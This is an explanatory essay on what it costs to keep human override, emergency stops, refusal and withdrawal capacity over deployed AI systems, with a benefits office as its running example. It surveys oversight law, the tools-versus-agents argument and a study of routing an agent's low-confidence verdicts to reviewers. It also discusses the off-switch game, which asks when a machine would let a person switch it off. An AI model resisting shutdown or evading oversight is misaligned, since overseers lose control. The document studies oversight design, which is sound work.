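# Human override and stop capacity in deployed AI systems: what it costs and how the cost varies by domain

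## What it takes to refuse, override or stop an AI system

Stop capacity is people's working ability to refuse, override, halt or withdraw an AI system that is already in use. A loan officer who can reverse a machine's credit decision has some of it, as does a hospital that could switch off its diagnostic software tomorrow and still read its scans. Maintaining this ability takes money and time, which offsets part of what automation saves, so people disagree about how much of it to keep. Some hold that human checks slow down useful systems. Others mainly fear that society will lose the ability to refuse AI systems. A third group points out that much human override fails when people need it, though organisations still pay for it.

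Refusal here means a person's decision not to let an AI system act, or not to be subject to it. This differs from a chatbot declining a request because its developers trained it to. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists such "refusal training" among the safeguards that can keep an image generator from producing sexual pictures of people without their consent. Stopping a deployed system also differs from pausing the development of new models. If a laboratory ended all training, the systems already at work in banks and public offices would keep running. Stopping a system also depends on the system obeying the command.

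### Five forms of stop capacity in a benefits office

An office that pays unemployment benefit might use an AI system to process claims. The system reads the application, checks it against other databases and works out whether the person qualifies, for how long and for how much. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples for the EU's AI law, describes several designs for such systems. In one, the system recommends an outcome to a case handler. In another, it generates the decision itself. In a third, it only flags suspicious applications, which a case handler then takes over. The design largely determines which kinds of stop the office has and when it must spend resources on them.

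| Form | What a person can do | Who holds it | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Consent to each decision before it takes effect | Case handler | Per action |
| Intervention | Watch the system decide, and correct it or take over | Supervisor | Per hour watched |
| Emergency stop | Halt the whole system at once | Duty manager | Per stop |
| Refusal by the person affected | Decline to have the system decide one's own case | Claimant | Per refusal, on top of a standing route to a human decision |
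| Withdrawal | Take the system out of service and carry on without it | Head of the agency, or a regulator | As a standing reserve of staff and procedures |

Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each day and a careful reading takes six minutes. Prior approval then takes 100 working hours a day, whether the system errs on one claim in ten or one in ten thousand, so it looks harder to justify as systems improve. Intervention takes far less time, because one supervisor on an eight-hour shift can cover the whole stream. But that leaves about 29 seconds per claim, so in practice the supervisor samples claims or waits for something to look wrong.

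An emergency stop costs little beyond building and testing the control until somebody uses it. Then claims pile up, payments go out late, and staff have to work out which decisions to trust before they restart the system. Sometimes the system turns out to have been deciding correctly, and the false stop caused this disruption unnecessarily. A duty manager who dreads false stops will wait for better evidence, and if the fault is real, wrong decisions will go out while she waits.

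When the claimant refuses, she draws on knowledge that the office may not have. She knows that she lost her job in March and that her employer recorded it as May. Her refusal only has an effect if the office lets her get a decision from a person instead. If that takes ten weeks and the machine takes a day, refusing burdens her as well as the office.

Most of the cost of being able to withdraw an AI system arises while the system is still running, because the organisation has to maintain a fallback, meaning the people, skills and procedures that do the work when the system is off. A claims office, for example, has to keep enough case handlers who can decide a claim unaided, even in weeks when the system decides nearly all of them. The body that orders a withdrawal may also not be the one that pays for it. The EU's AI Office supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models and, according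 to the Omnibus recitals on EUR-Lex, can decide to withdraw or recall a system from the market. The offices that relied on the system then have to find staff to do its work.

### Consent and correction

People commonly use "human in the loop" to describe both a case handler who approves claims and a supervisor who watches them go through. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that these are different kinds of role, distinguished by what happens if the person does nothing. They define a person as in the loop only if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, a role they call constitutive and compare to a gate. A person is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

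A well-known scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens puts two similar-looking arrangements on adjacent levels. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6, it acts unless the human vetoes the action within a limited time. The scale treats this difference as one more increment, but Baum and Laux see it as the point where the person changes from a gate, without whose approval nothing happens, to a switch that can stop the system. If the case handler in the benefits office is ill, an approval requirement leaves claimants waiting, while a veto window lets decisions go out without anyone reading them.

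Corrections also differ in what they can still change. A synchronous correction comes before the individual decision takes effect, however much time passes first. If the office holds each day's decisions overnight for a batch review, that review is still synchronous. An asynchronous correction, such as a weekly reading of the logs, can only change how the system treats later claims. In the mode Baum and Laux call anticipatory, people set limits beforehand and revise them based on what the system does. For example, the office might let the system grant a benefit by itself but never revoke one.

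Asynchronous review scales well, but it can leave reviewers unsure whether their work matters. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they read the conversation logs of an AI learning assistant used by 159 students. The tutors marked undesirable answers and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to establish the quality of that feedback first, so it went into the assistant only once. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their interventions made a difference, and that doubt persisted after the researchers redesigned the interface. Eight tutors on one course are weak evidence about benefits offices, and Faas and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply elsewhere. Still, an office that logs its supervisors' corrections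 but seldom acts on them would be paying for hours of review that corrected little.

Baum and Laux conclude from their distinction that oversight in the strict sense is always corrective. Someone who must click "approve" on every claim is part of the process, and if she clicks without judging, the office has an approval step but no oversight. They apply this to Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". As worded, the article requires only that a human be involved somewhere in the process. A perfunctory approver can satisfy it, though a well-prepared supervisor who can intervene may protect the claimant better.

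### Why the right to stop can be empty

Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is both systematically prepared to monitor the system and intervene, and in a position to do so, so as to reduce the risks substantially. They admit that there is no settled threshold for "substantially".

Suppose a case handler needs a manager's signature to reverse a decision, and the manager counts reversals against her. She lacks the authority to override the system, even if her screen has a button for it. Another handler may have the authority but see only a risk score, without the evidence she would need to dispute it. A lack of independent information can also be harder to notice. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who has worked with an early-warning system in intensive care for so long that she has come to see danger as the system does. She may still override it, but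 her judgement is no longer an independent check. A case handler who has spent years reading claims alongside a fraud score could lose her independence in the same way. With only the 29 seconds per claim, a handler would have too little time to check the system's decisions even if she had everything else she needed.

The missing fallback is the hardest gap to notice because it makes no difference on an ordinary day. Suppose the office has let its experienced case handlers go. The duty manager still has her emergency stop and full authority to use it, but she knows that if she presses it, nobody will get paid, so she will tolerate a great many wrong decisions first. This is loss of refusal, in which people may still be entitled to say no to a system but can no longer do so in practice.

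In small offices, the only person available to oversee the system is often the one who already approves its decisions. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable and suggest two remedies, both of which add to the cost. One is to add layers of oversight, so that someone independent reviews the pattern of decisions even if no one independent reviews each one. The other is to design the software to flag disagreements between the handler and an outside benchmark.

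### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes several of these conditions legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which generally include those that evaluate a person's eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*, with the amendments of July 2026) requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, by means that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider, the firm that develops the system or puts it on the market, must either build in those means or identify measures for the deployer, here the benefits office, to carry out.

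Overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's capabilities and limits and to monitor it for malfunctions. They must be able to interpret its output correctly and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They must be free to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state, where it does no further harm.

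For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Union or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. The rule is hard to reconcile with the claim that oversight is always corrective, because the law counts this confirmation as human oversight even though the deployer needs it before acting. Baum and Laux partly answer this by granting that whether a check counts as corrective depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. The software produces its match without anyone's consent, and only the action that follows needs confirmation.

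Article 14 does not cover all five forms. It gives its powers to the people assigned to oversee the system, so it gives claimants no right of refusal. It also does not require the office to keep staff who can decide claims by hand, so a benefits system could meet every requirement of the article even if the office could not switch it off and keep deciding claims.

The article does not yet bind the office. It was to apply to systems of this kind from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already in service before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but for systems intended for public authorities the exemption ends on 2 August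 2030. Recital 40 of the amending law attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time, and says that keeping the old date would have significantly increased implementation costs. Those are the costs of complying with all the high-risk rules before the standards exist, so they do not show what human oversight costs by itself.

### Six features that change the price

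Medicine, finance, transport and software agents differ in six features that affect what a stop costs and whether it makes anyone safer. One is the time available to decide. A benefits office can hold a claim for a day without much harm. Baum and Laux contrast this with a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. It acts too fast for any driver to correct, so people can only adjust its sensitivity beforehand. When decisions come that quickly, people can neither approve each one in advance nor intervene.

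The number of actions per reviewer determines how much staff time prior approval takes and how closely reviewers can watch for actions that need intervention. If an office's claims double, it must either double its reading hours or halve the time it spends on each claim.

What it takes to stop a system also depends heavily on whether it has a safe state. A car can park, and Article 14 is based on the assumption that a halted system can reach some equivalent. If the benefits system halts, people who live on the payments go without, so designers have to create a safe state, such as one where existing payments continue while new decisions wait for a human.

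How easily the harm can be reversed also matters. The office can pay a wrongly refused claim later, with arrears, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Correcting errors afterwards may be good enough when they are easy to reverse, but the case for a gate is stronger when they are not, even if it takes 100 hours a day.

A faulty update can cause errors in the same kind of claim on the same morning in every office that runs the software, whereas a careless case handler affects only her own claims. Each reviewer may see just one or two odd cases and think little of them. A central emergency stop is therefore more valuable when many copies fail together, and the fallback needs enough capacity for all the offices at once.

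The remaining feature is whether people can do the work without the system. In the benefits office they can, as long as someone still knows the rules and has practice applying them. Once that knowledge is gone, withdrawal is no longer a real option. Prior approval also becomes less effective, because a handler who could not decide a claim herself is poorly placed to judge the system's answer.

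## The case that human override slows deployment and automation

Critics of human override start with the staff time it takes, such as the 100 hours a day spent on prior approval in the benefits office. They argue that people are slow and expensive compared with the system, and that the share of the work people must handle limits the gains from automation. They add that waiting for a person delays the system's benefits, and that competitors who remove people from the process will win.

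### Tools and agents

The essayist Gwern makes an influential version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, a response to a proposal to make powerful AI safe by keeping it as a tool. Holden Karnofsky, who put the idea forward in 2011, used Google Maps as his example. The software works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. The proposal was that if AI systems stayed tools, people would approve and execute every action themselves and get the same results without the risk.

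Gwern thinks tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. One is that an AI will learn better if it can choose which data to learn from or how long to work on a problem. This reason matters less for human control of deployed systems, because a benefits system could choose its own training examples and still wait for a case handler to approve each payment.

His economic reason applies directly. People mostly want results, and advice is a substitute for them. A driver who asks for directions would rather be driven there, and an investor would rather have the profit than a tip that is useful for only a few microseconds. An agent can deliver the result, while a tool leaves a person to finish the work. As the AI improves, that person accounts for more of the remaining time and cost. A firm might therefore replace the person with a system that is worse in many respects but much faster or cheaper.

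Gwern also argues that the person's contribution shrinks over time and can turn negative. His best example is "advanced chess", where people play with help from chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players chose among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help by preparing openings. Gwern concludes that eventually there is "not much point to keeping the human in the loop at all".

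Chess suits this argument unusually well because every game has a clear result, so players could tell when the human had become a handicap. But a benefits office seldom finds out which of its refusals were wrong. Gwern's aviation example is weaker. He points out that human error now causes most airline accidents and doubts that pilots make flights safer on balance, but accident counts leave out flights that pilots saved.

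### The bottleneck

The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. As engineers speed up one part of a process, the total time depends more and more on the parts that stay slow. Gwern applies the law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, even a program that took no time could only double the speed.

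The same thing happens in slower work. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes, of which 10 are a person's review. An AI system then does the other 50 minutes' work in one. The task now takes 11 minutes, so it is about 5.5 times faster. If the AI does its part k times faster than before, the overall gain is

60 / (10 + 50/k)

and this can never exceed 6, however large k becomes. A new model that is twice as fast again saves only 30 seconds.

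Automation also makes dropping the review more tempting. Before automation, dropping it would have cut the task from 60 minutes to 50. Afterwards, it cuts the task from 11 minutes to one. The review still takes 10 minutes, but its share of the total time has risen from a sixth to ten-elevenths.

Some of this pressure is already visible in companies. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence, telecoms and aviation about their use of generative AI. Those in enterprise software consistently reported that people have to check AI output, and that this work is growing faster than people's capacity to do it. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and did not measure workloads, so the interviews show what practitioners notice but not how large the problem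 is.

The calculation measures only how long one task takes from start to finish. An organisation that cares more about how many tasks it completes can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, each clearing six tasks an hour, which adds to its wage bill but not to its completion times. It can also reduce the average review time by checking fewer tasks. If people review only one task in ten, the average task takes two minutes and the gain rises from 5.5 times to 30.

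The delay can also be a greater loss than the staff time spent on review. If the benefits system is right about 980 of 1,000 claims and the office holds them all for a day, 980 people wait for money they should already have so that staff can look for 20 mistakes. Advocates of automated cars similarly argue that lives are lost while a safer technology is delayed. How much a delay matters depends on the work. A development lead for airline crew-planning software, interviewed by Bosch and colleagues, found AI most valuable for real-time recovery, when schedules have gone wrong and the results show within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning. If he is right, waiting for a person's approval would add the most delay, relative to the pace of the work, where AI is most useful.

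### Competition and decisions at machine speed

An organisation without rivals can decide that a 5.5-fold gain is enough, but a trading firm may not have that choice, because a faster firm will take the trade first. Gwern claims that competition penalises users of tools generally, and that some people will choose agents whatever others prefer. He grants that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but insists that "the pressure will always be there".

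People who regard the trend toward more agentic AI as dangerous often accept the economic explanation for it. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building superhuman AI. A page on its website, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, says that AI laboratories are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it.

War is the clearest case, since a faster enemy can punish delay severely. Gwern describes the US Air Force's struggle to hire and keep enough drone pilots, and he sees signs that operational pressure was reducing the remaining human control to a formality. Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College but write in a personal capacity, develop the military argument further in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*.

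Hill and Gerras criticise an approach they call "humans with AI", in which AI informs decisions about lethal force but people make them. Its supporters reason that people and machines together should outperform either alone because each has abilities the other lacks. Hill and Gerras reply that the combination can do worse if the person cannot keep up. Sensors and autonomous weapons will produce more decisions, and more complicated ones, at a pace commanders do not control. When one decision comes late, the weapons that depended on it are no longer coordinated, and the next decision is based on older information.

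Their title refers to a scene in the American sitcom *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. She stuffs the ones she can't wrap into her hat and blouse, and the supervisor, seeing no unwrapped chocolates, has the belt run faster. Hill and Gerras expect officers under similar pressure to improvise. They might bundle many small decisions into one approval and lose sight of what they are approving, accept the AI's recommendations without proper scrutiny, or change the system's settings without permission, for instance to let it handle more decisions alone. The machine would then be making the decisions while a person remained formally in control.

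One example of excessive deference comes from Gaza, where Israel has reportedly used an AI system called Lavender to select bombing targets. One user described spending 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Hill and Gerras conclude that military AI that makes lethal decisions without human intervention is "probably inevitable". They support this with reasoning and anecdotes rather than measurements of how such systems perform. The Lavender account shows that human approval can become a formality, but not that the machine's choices were good enough to use without approval. A reader could accept all their points about bottlenecks and still conclude that an army should strike only as many targets as its officers can examine. Hill and Gerras resist that conclusion because the enemy helps set the pace in high-intensity war. Their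 argument therefore applies to other fields where rivals set the pace, such as trading, but much less to a benefits office that chooses its own deadlines.

Law can also hold back competitive pressure, at least for a time. Bosch and colleagues spoke to a senior architect in defence surveillance whose country's law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. He said that the law, rather than any limit of the technology, kept people in this role, and that the legal framework would change rapidly in an active conflict. This is one architect's forecast, but it suggests that competition can change the rules themselves, so a legal requirement for human approval may be least secure when the pressure to drop it is greatest.

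### When reviewing a case pays

So far the argument has counted what review costs. Review also prevents harm, so a fair test has to compare the two. Reviewing a case before the system acts on it pays when

p·d·H > c + D + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm that review prevents. The system makes an error with probability p, the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, and each uncaught error does harm H. On the right, c is the reviewer's cost per case and D is the cost of the delay. The last term is the benefit lost to false stops. The system is right in a share 1 − p of cases, the reviewer wrongly blocks a share f of those, and each blocked action loses a benefit B.

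The figures below are purely illustrative. They assume that reviewers catch half of all errors (d = 50%) and wrongly block 3% of correct actions. They also assume that an error does $1,000 of harm, a review costs $4, the delay costs $1 and a blocked action loses $50.

| Per 1,000 cases | System errs in 2% of cases | System errs in 0.5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 20 | 5 |
| Errors caught, on average | 10 | 2.5 |
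| Harm prevented | $10,000 | $2,500 |
| Cost of reviewers | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Cost of delay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit lost to false stops | $1,470 | $1,493 |
| Net result of review | gain of $3,530 | loss of $3,993 |

Review gains $3.53 a case at the 2% error rate but loses $3.99 a case at 0.5%. The reviewers are equally good and cost the same in both columns, but the better system gives them fewer errors to catch. The cost of false stops also rises slightly, because there are more correct actions to block. With these numbers, review loses money once the error rate falls below about 1.3%.

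So the net benefit of review falls as systems improve, unless H rises. H may well rise, because organisations tend to trust a better system with bigger decisions. The benefits office might begin by letting its system grant new claims and later let it revoke existing benefits, where a mistake could make someone lose their home. At an error rate of 0.5%, review is worth its cost again once the average error does more than about $2,600 of harm.

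The result is also sensitive to d. Even with the worse system, review loses money if reviewers catch less than about a third of the errors, and there is evidence that reviewers often miss errors. An average value for H can also mislead. If most errors are harmless but one in ten thousand is catastrophic, an office may run for years without seeing the kind of error that most affects the calculation.

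Using the inequality also requires knowing p, but an office learns its error rate partly by reviewing cases. Suppose it reviews a random 50 of its 1,000 daily cases instead of all of them. By the figures above, this loses about $200 a day at the 0.5% error rate. But if a faulty update raises the error rate to 20%, the reviewers should catch about five errors that day, compared with about one every eight days normally. The argument against reviewing every case is therefore much weaker when applied to a small sample.

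### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

Reviewing some cases can also be profitable when reviewing all of them would lose money. Suppose the better system makes 80% of its errors in the fifth of cases where it is least confident. The error rate in those cases is 2%, so reviewing each one gains $3.53. How much human work an organisation needs therefore depends on how many mistakes the system makes and how well its confidence predicts them.

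Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *READY or Not* with AI agents that audit medical records. They ran 16 agent systems, each a language model with software for looking up records and doing calculations, on the same 750 cases. One question was whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent had to find the relevant measurements, apply the clinical standard and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate" (too little data, or medically ambiguous). It also had to state its confidence as a percentage.

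The oversight policy was a confidence threshold. The organisation would accept any verdict at or above the threshold and send the rest to a human reviewer. Since the reviewer comes in only after the agent has finished, the researchers could run each agent once and then work out what would have happened under every threshold. The reliability R of the person and the system together is

R = s·a + (1 − s)·r

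where s is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the agent's accuracy on those, and r is the reviewer's accuracy on the others.

The researchers looked for the cheapest threshold that met a target for reliability (R). If every review costs the same, that is the threshold that sends the fewest cases to people. For a target of 76%, they chose the threshold using 375 of the cases and required 81% reliability there, in case the threshold suited those cases by chance. They then tested it, unchanged, on the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

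GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate by themselves, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 had to send 147 test cases (39.2%) to a person, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 111 (29.6%). Sonnet 5's confidence scores were better at separating its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Given one correct and one wrong verdict at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct one about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 (counting ties as half). As a result, about 84% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 passed without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

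Chatrath and colleagues warn that comparing agents at one target can mislead, because an agent that states only a few different confidence values can be given only a few review thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. But this problem doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5. When the researchers looked for the least review each needed to reach 80% reliability on the test cases, it was 29.3% of cases for GPT-5.4 and 12.0% for Sonnet 5.

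Across the 16 systems, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so a more accurate agent may still be poor at showing where it needs help. Accuracy did affect the total amount of review, though. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, which tied for the highest accuracy, needed the least review of the systems that qualified, at 21.3% and 22.4% of cases. GLM-5.2 was just as accurate and sent only 10.9% of cases to review, but it failed to qualify because its lower bound was 72.5%.

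No human reviewed these cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would be right 90% of the time, even on the cases the agent found hardest. The difference in review rates between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 depends heavily on this figure. If reviewers are right only 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 needs review on 68.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 41.6%. If reviewers are always right, the rates are nearly equal, at 27.2% and 25.6%. The researchers also did not measure how long a review takes or what it costs.

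Their results also depend on how they define success. In an appendix, they apply a stricter standard, under which a correct verdict fails if the agent made a serious mistake in reaching it. The appendix text describes both systems in the main pair as undeployable under this standard, but the table shows both qualifying, with review rates of 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5.

All the authors list an affiliation with Scale AI, which sells data and evaluation services to businesses that build and use AI. None of the 16 systems is Scale AI's own, but the company stands to gain if businesses decide they need this kind of test before deployment.

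The 76% target is also low for medical work, since it allows almost one verdict in four to be wrong. These were audits of past care, so no patient was waiting for the answer. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of cases to people, partly because the method's five-point margin then required 90% accuracy on the first set of cases, the same accuracy assumed for the human reviewer.

Under the bottleneck argument, selective review raises the limit on the speedup but does not remove it. If only 29.6% of the earlier 60-minute tasks needed their ten-minute review, the average task would take about four minutes, and the speedup would be about 15 times instead of 5.5. Even if the AI worked instantly, the speedup could not be much more than 20 times.

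### Approval compared with other kinds of stop

Most of this argument concerns prior approval. Gwern argues against having people approve and carry out every action. A system that acts by itself but has an off switch is already an agent in his sense, so his economic argument gives little reason to remove the switch. Hill and Gerras likewise argue against making each strike wait for a person, but they do not discuss whether a commander should be able to shut the whole system down.

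An emergency stop adds no time to the 11-minute task until somebody uses it. One of the engineers Bosch and colleagues interviewed, a consultant on underwater vehicles, said his coworkers had extended a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a later trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and set off its kill switch, which would have added no time if the mission had gone well.

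Giving claimants the right to refuse an automated decision also takes much less staff time than having a person approve every decision, as long as few claimants use it. If 20 of the 1,000 daily claimants ask for a human decision and each decision takes six minutes, the office needs two extra hours of work a day instead of 100, though it still needs staff who are able to make those decisions.

The competitive threat to an organisation's ability to withdraw an AI system comes from payroll costs rather than the speed of each decision, because an organisation that keeps experienced staff as a fallback spends more every month than a rival that lets them go.

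A cheap emergency stop may also be of little use where machines act fastest. Gwern observes that high-frequency trading firms cannot have many people in the loop, so when a program goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone understands the problem. Like the designers of a car that brakes by itself, these firms have to set limits in advance that halt the program automatically.

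## The reply that the danger is losing the ability to refuse

The speed argument mostly does not address the off switch. According to the reply, it is acceptable for AI systems to take over a great deal of work, and quickly where they do it well, as long as people can still refuse a particular system and carry on without it. On this view, the danger is losing the ability to refuse, and slower deployment is worth its drawbacks only where it helps people keep that ability.

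### Where the idea comes from

The position has no standard statement, and its parts come from writers with different worries. In November 2023, an essayist writing for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, sketched four versions of the year 2040 by asking "can humans say 'no' to AI, and can AI say 'no' to humans?" In the version called "AI as Infrastructure", AI systems do as they are told, and people know enough about them to make reasonable choices about their use. The systems are much like corporations, influential but largely subject to human decisions. This is close to what supporters of the reply want, although the essayist preferred a world where AI systems could also refuse illegal or unethical orders.

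*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains how a whole society could lose its influence over governments and firms. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people leverage even where they have no formal vote. A state that can staff its offices and army with machines has less reason to listen to its people. It is enough for machines to be the cheaper choice in one workplace after another, even if every AI system obeys. The paper adds that people cannot count on using one kind of influence to protect another, since firms that no longer need workers can still spend money on politics. Its argument is theoretical, and it does not measure how far the process has gone.

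Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, describe how people could lose agency even when AI systems do what they intend. Intentions can be influenced, so a system can satisfy people more easily by changing what they want. If an adviser keeps dropping options from its list, its user still chooses freely, but among fewer options. In their simulations, an AI system that could affect people's values changed them drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations are simple, and the paper is about superhuman AI and sets self-driving cars aside, so it is not evidence about a benefits office. Its remedy also fits poorly with the reply, because Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more of the work of judging whether human agency is safe, and a defender of refusal would want people to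 keep that work.

Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, comes closest to the reply's wording by calling for a theory of "preservable human refusal". Kim separates the ability to shut a system down from the ability to keep it off while colleagues and institutions press to restart it. The distinction is useful because an office might keep a system off for an hour but give in after a week. The evidence for it is more limited. Kim cites a survey of 301 American adults as evidence that people used AI before they felt close to it, but a survey taken at one point in time can't establish that order. A second study followed 234 students in Singapore and found that habitual use predicted growing attachment. Neither study tested whether anyone could keep a system switched off.

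### What a working stop is worth

A stop can be the reason that deploying a system makes sense at all. The mathematics comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow or forbid it. It does not know U, the action's value to that person. Acting at once is worth E[U] on average and switching off is worth 0, so without the person the robot can get at best the larger of the two. If it waits, and the person knows U and chooses sensibly, then good actions go ahead and bad ones do not. The gain from waiting is

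E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is never negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to show that a machine unsure of what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone, and that the reason weakens if the person is likely to choose badly. The same expression also gives the value of a stop to an organisation that is deciding whether to deploy a system.

Suppose a system gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 with probability 0.1. Its expected value is 9 − 20 = −11, so the organisation should not deploy it. With a perfect, free stop, the organisation keeps the gains and avoids the loss, so the expected value rises to 9 and the system becomes worth deploying.

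| Chance that the system is harmful | Expected value without a stop | Expected value with a perfect stop | What the stop is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −11 | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | −0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 9.79 | 9.99 | 0.2 |

At 10% and 5%, deployment is justified only with the stop. At 1%, the organisation would deploy even without it, so the stop is only insurance. Like reviewing every case, the stop becomes less valuable as the system gets safer.

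Real stops sometimes fail. If the stop works with probability q, the system with the 10% risk is worth 9 − 20(1 − q), so the stop must work at least 55% of the time for deployment to break even. If maintaining the stop costs 3, it must work at least 70% of the time. The stop counts as working only if somebody notices the fault and halts the system before the harm is done, so a reliable button does not help much if people recognise the fault only half the time.

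The formula also sets the value of stopping at zero, which assumes that the organisation can go back to working as it did before. Let S be the loss from carrying on without the system. With a perfect stop, the example is worth 9 − 0.1 × S, which is 6 if S is 30 and zero if S is 90.

Now suppose S was close to zero when the organisation deployed the system and has grown to 250 by the time the fault appears. A sensible manager leaves the system on, because letting the fault run costs 200 and stopping costs 250. The organisation has therefore lost its ability to refuse.

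### How an organisation loses it without deciding to

S can grow this much without anyone choosing it. Before automation, the benefits office needed about 13 case handlers to read 1,000 claims a day at six minutes each. If 15% of them leave each year and the office reasonably does not replace them, about seven remain after four years, and they could decide 560 claims a day. If the office then switched the system off, 440 claims would go unread on the first day and 8,800 after 20 working days. This assumes the seven are as quick as they used to be, which is unlikely if they have seldom decided a claim alone.

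Procedures for working without the system also lapse. When the rules on part-time earnings change, the supplier updates the software, but nobody updates the manual that a handler would need. The office stops printing its paper form because hardly anyone asks for it. Each of these savings is sensible while the system works.

Meanwhile, other systems come to rely on this one. The housing department might start using the benefits decision to set rent support, so halting benefits decisions would also halt rent support. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an executive at the software firm ThoughtSpot says large companies run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services. Shutting down everything that one faulty agent shares with the rest would stop the business too, and might do more damage than the agent. The executive says companies should know which passwords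 and network connections each agent can use, and be able to cut off one system without affecting the others. That would keep S small, but only for organisations that have mapped their own connections, and the executive says most have limited visibility into their AI suppliers.

Alternatives outside the organisation can disappear as well. Once most offices have bought the same product, rival suppliers close and there are no trained handlers left to hire. The supplier might also end the service. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, argues in ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that by relying on foreign technology firms the UK has handed them "an effective kill switch" over its infrastructure. He sells the domestic alternative, so he has an interest in saying so, but he points to a benefit of fallbacks that the formula leaves out.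 A fallback protects the office both when it wants to stop the system and when somebody else stops it.

### Adoption that cannot be undone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a similar problem for whole economies. They model a new technology that raises productivity but may turn out to do serious damage, and that different sectors can adopt at different times. If the damage appears, sectors still using the old technology are safe, but those that have switched may be unable to switch back. Waiting is valuable because the danger may become clear before more sectors switch. They conclude that adoption should be gradual. When the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress can even be a reason to adopt more slowly, because there is more to lose. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because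 they do not bear all the damage.

Joshua Gans (2024) disputes the case for delay in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He shows that the value of waiting depends on how people find out about harm. If the knowledge comes with time, waiting helps. But if people learn about harms mainly by using the technology, they learn little by waiting, and faster adoption reveals problems sooner. His case is stronger when adoption is reversible.

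A small calculation shows how much the two arguments share. Suppose 100 offices could use the system with the 10% risk, and only use will reveal whether it is harmful. If all 100 adopt it at once and cannot withdraw, the expected result is −1,100. If one office goes first, it expects to lose 11, but there is a 90% chance that the trial goes well and the other 99 follow, gaining 990 in total. The expected total is then 880, ignoring the delay. Somebody had to use the system to learn anything, as Gans says, and it mattered that the other 99 had not yet committed, as Acemoglu and Lensman say. The result also depends on the trial exposing the fault, and a trial at one office would miss a fault that appears only when all the offices are connected.

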